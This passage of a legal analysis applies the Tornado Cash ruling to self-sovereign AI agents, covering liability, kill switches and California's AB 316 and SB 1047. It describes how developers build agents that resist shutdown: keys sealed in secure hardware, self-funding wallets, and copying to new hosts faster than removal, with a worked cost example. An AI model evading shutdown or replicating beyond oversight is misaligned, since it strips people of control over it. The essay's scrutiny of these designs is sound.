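Some developers now want to make AI agents as hard to interfere with as immutable contracts, which do only what their code specifies. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, such as trading tokens or running a social media account. If nobody can stop such an agent, its makers might argue that nobody owns it, as the Tornado Cash users argued about the pools. Little published work seems to apply *Van Loon* directly to AI agents, and the comparison fails at several points.

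### How developers build one

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that can acquire the resources to keep itself running and can act without continuing human involvement. An ordinary agent runs on a company's servers under somebody's account, so either the company or the account holder can shut it down. To prevent this, a developer first secures the agent's keys by running it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), an agent can generate its own cryptographic keys there, and even the person who deployed it cannot extract them or sign in its place. The hardware also produces a proof of which code it is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has altered the code (Hu and Rong, *Sovereign Agents*,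 2026).

The agent also needs a model and a computer. Developers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and networks that rent out machines belonging to many independent owners. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) reports that services such as Venice.ai already sell access to models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. The agent pays from its own wallet, which it fills by trading, selling analysis or issuing a token.

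In Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, each agent issues a token and can create further agents. Hu and Rong report that even the original developers cannot terminate these agents. But a developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) said his team had added a kill switch that makes the server stop running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. The two accounts are compatible if the rule is automatic and no individual can trigger it. Even then, the token's holders could collectively stop an agent by selling.

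The same developer described a system in which a single key, a multisig or a DAO can control an agent's updates. Anyone who can send an update effectively has an admin key, even if they cannot read the agent's memory. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a similar arrangement, in which the person who deploys the agent holds owner keys, sets its objective and takes the surplus. An agent with its own wallet may therefore have an off-switch much like an upgradeable contract's.

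Sealed hardware also doesn't stop a machine's owner from unplugging it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns against treating an agent with a wallet as independent, because operators can still shut down the models or servers it relies on. Qu and colleagues think an agent escapes this dependence only when it can copy itself to new hosts faster than anyone removes the copies.

If each copy of an agent earns $40 a day, costs $30 a day to run and costs $100 to set up, it can pay for another copy every ten days. The agent will eventually disappear if hosts shut down the average copy after a week, but it can spread if they take a month. A pool on Ethereum does not need to keep replacing itself like this, because no single host can remove it.

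Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, partly because agents could not reliably earn enough money to support themselves. Their evidence for this explanation came from tests of 2025 systems and is probably already out of date.

### What the builders say about responsibility

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people who had deployed decentralized agents, and analysed ten public talks. They found that the main motive for deploying such agents was trust. One developer said people trust an agent with a token because a human who held the keys might dump the token on the market. Another asked how anyone could deposit money with an agent without proof that nobody had left a way to hijack it. Tornado Cash's founders had a similar reason to give up the operator role.

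The paper does not list avoiding liability among the motives it reports, but its sample is small, and people with that motive might not tell a researcher. One developer did connect control to responsibility, saying that someone else had launched a coin associated with the team's agent, but "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". That overstates the law, since control is only one of several grounds for liability. Still, a developer who believes this has a reason to give up the power to stop an agent.

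The interviewees also worried about what happens afterwards. In Spore.fun, outsiders repeatedly posted about a token until an agent treated the token as its own. A pool has no memory that strangers can corrupt. Its age is at least some evidence of safety, whereas an agent that has behaved well for a year may still receive a message tomorrow that changes its behaviour. The expected benefit of an off-switch may therefore stay high for longer with an agent than with a pool.

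Yet adding an off switch means users must again trust a human, which they wanted to avoid. Some interviewees suggested human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a group of signers who could freeze an agent. A power limited to freezing the agent, like a pause-only key, seems a good compromise. If customers had deposits with the agent, the developer would also need code that returned them during a freeze. Proving that the freeze had worked would be harder. One developer pointed out that it is very difficult to show that an agent has shut down for good and will not restart elsewhere.

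### Which premises survive

The Fifth Circuit relied on several facts about the pools, and few of them carry over cleanly.

| Fact about the immutable pools | Is it true of an agent with no operator? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can change or disconnect them | Only if the agent can keep finding new hosts |
| They do nothing until a user prompts them | No |
| They involve no human effort | Largely, once the agent is running |
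| They are not a party to any agreement | Formally yes, but an agent's promises may bind a person behind it |

The first fact mattered most to the court's conclusion that nobody could own the pools. An AI agent's host can disconnect it, but that power is weak evidence of ownership, just as a landlord who can cut off the electricity does not own the tenant's television. The host's power therefore undermines any claim that the agent is beyond human control, but it does not establish who owns the agent, if anyone does.

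The agent's money is easier to classify, because coins in a wallet are property under the court's definition. But the software that controls the wallet's key cannot legally own anything, so a court would look for a person with an interest in the coins.

How easily OFAC could find a person's interest to block would depend on the agent's design. Qu and colleagues describe agents that share a wallet with their developer, agents that keep their own wallets but send the developer part of their surplus, and agents that keep everything. A developer who can empty a shared wallet has an interest in the money and can cut off the agent's funds. One who only collects a share may have given up all control and still be in a position like Roman Storm's, with a continuing income from a service she set up. OFAC would have serious trouble finding an interest to block only with agents that keep everything.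 Qu and colleagues expect designs that pay the developer to appear earlier, because developers have a financial incentive to build them.

The court's definition of a service does not fit AI agents well. An agent that offers bookkeeping to strangers without anyone telling it to is hard to call a tool. But if a service requires human effort, as Judge Willett held, an accounting business run entirely by AI provides no services, because no human does the bookkeeping. A court faced with such a business would probably look for a better definition.

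Agreements made through AI agents are harder to classify. The pools were not contracts because a user had no counterparty, and an AI agent is not a legal person either. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that software cannot enter agreements or be liable, though the company that provides it might be its customer's legal agent. The federal E-SIGN Act recognises contracts formed through "electronic agents" if the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

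Suppose an agent takes $500 from a customer to build a website and delivers nothing. If a developer set the agent up to sell websites and receives part of the income, the customer has a good argument that the promise was the developer's. But if the agent keeps all its earnings and is a distant copy of one released anonymously years ago, she may have nobody to sue. She is then in a similar position to someone who uses an immutable pool, except that she received a promise.

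Chanté Eliaszadeh, a lawyer interviewed in *AI Agents Can Move Money* (Jaupi, 2026), said that the test for liability "will usually follow control". She placed an agent that trades through decentralized finance protocols somewhere between immutable contracts that nobody controls, as in *Van Loon*, and a DAO whose members may be liable, as in *Ooki*. She thinks the result depends on how the loss happened and whether the deployer, the website's operator or the token holders exercised control. This is a sensible starting point for a civil claim about a bad trade, but it is less reliable for criminal cases, since Pertsev and Storm were convicted over a service whose core they could no longer control.

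### Punishing the maker and stopping the agent

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses Pertsev's case to separate two problems. An "accountability gap" exists when nobody can identify a responsible person. An "incapacitation gap" exists when a court can identify and punish someone, but the punishment does not stop the system. Tornado Cash had only the second problem, because the pools kept running after a court sentenced Pertsev to prison.

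They conclude that deterrence fails too, because the threat of prison had no effect on the protocol's operation. This conflates two effects of punishment. Sending Pertsev to prison could not change code that was already on Ethereum, but it might discourage another programmer from publishing something similar. Whether it has done so is unknown, and the pools' continued operation is not evidence either way.

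The distinction is more useful for judging proposed remedies. Hu and Rong discuss the "Algorithmic Corporation", a proposed legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would operate. It would give victims someone to sue, but a judgment against the owners would not by itself stop an agent running on other people's machines. Qu and colleagues consider a limited legal personality, under which an agent could be sued and required to carry insurance. They warn that full personhood could shield the people who profit from the agent, and they would keep those people liable as well. Keeping them liable seems essential, because otherwise a developer could give a risky agent $1,000 and its victims could recover no more than that.

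Stopping an agent means reaching its hosts. Hu and Rong argue that hosts cannot fairly be held responsible for what a sealed program does, because they cannot see it. That is a good reason not to blame them for harm they didn't know about, but they can still end a job once someone identifies it. Investigators might find the hosts by following the agent's payments on a public blockchain. Cutting off other services may also work. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents fail when they lose their data feeds or access to outside software. Tornado Cash's code kept running after the sanctions, even though it lost most of its users, but an agent that loses its customers may be unable to pay its hosts.

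### California's two approaches

California has legislated on part of this problem. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Baker Botts, added *section 1714.46* to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not defend herself by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". She can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, about the fault of other people.

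The section does not make anyone liable by itself. A victim must still prove an ordinary claim, such as negligence, and the effect of a missing off-switch depends on what carelessness she alleges. If she says the developer should have shut the agent down, the developer can answer that this was impossible. That answer concerns the developer's own powers, so the section probably does not bar it. If she says the developer should never have released an agent that nobody could stop, the missing off-switch supports her claim. The developer's best remaining argument may then be that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do after two years of changing its own code.

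Liability under AB 316 does not require control, so a developer gains little by giving up control. But the statute probably does not cover Tornado Cash's pools, because it defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a pool applies fixed rules.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, did refer to control. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The bill used the same limit for reporting safety incidents involving modified versions. A company that published its model's weights would have needed a way to stop its own copies, but not copies that others had downloaded.

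Under SB 1047, a company's duty to shut down a model applied only while it controlled the model, but the bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. This combination is better than either duty alone, because a company doesn't have to shut down a model it no longer controls, and it can't easily avoid responsibility by publishing the model first.

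The bill would have done little about most self-sovereign agents, which can run on models much cheaper than those it covered. Another provision came closer, requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis. But an agent mostly needs computing to run a finished model, often on a small machine, so the duty would not have covered it. A similar duty for companies that rent machines to agents would fall on people who can stop them, provided someone could tell the company which sealed program to end.
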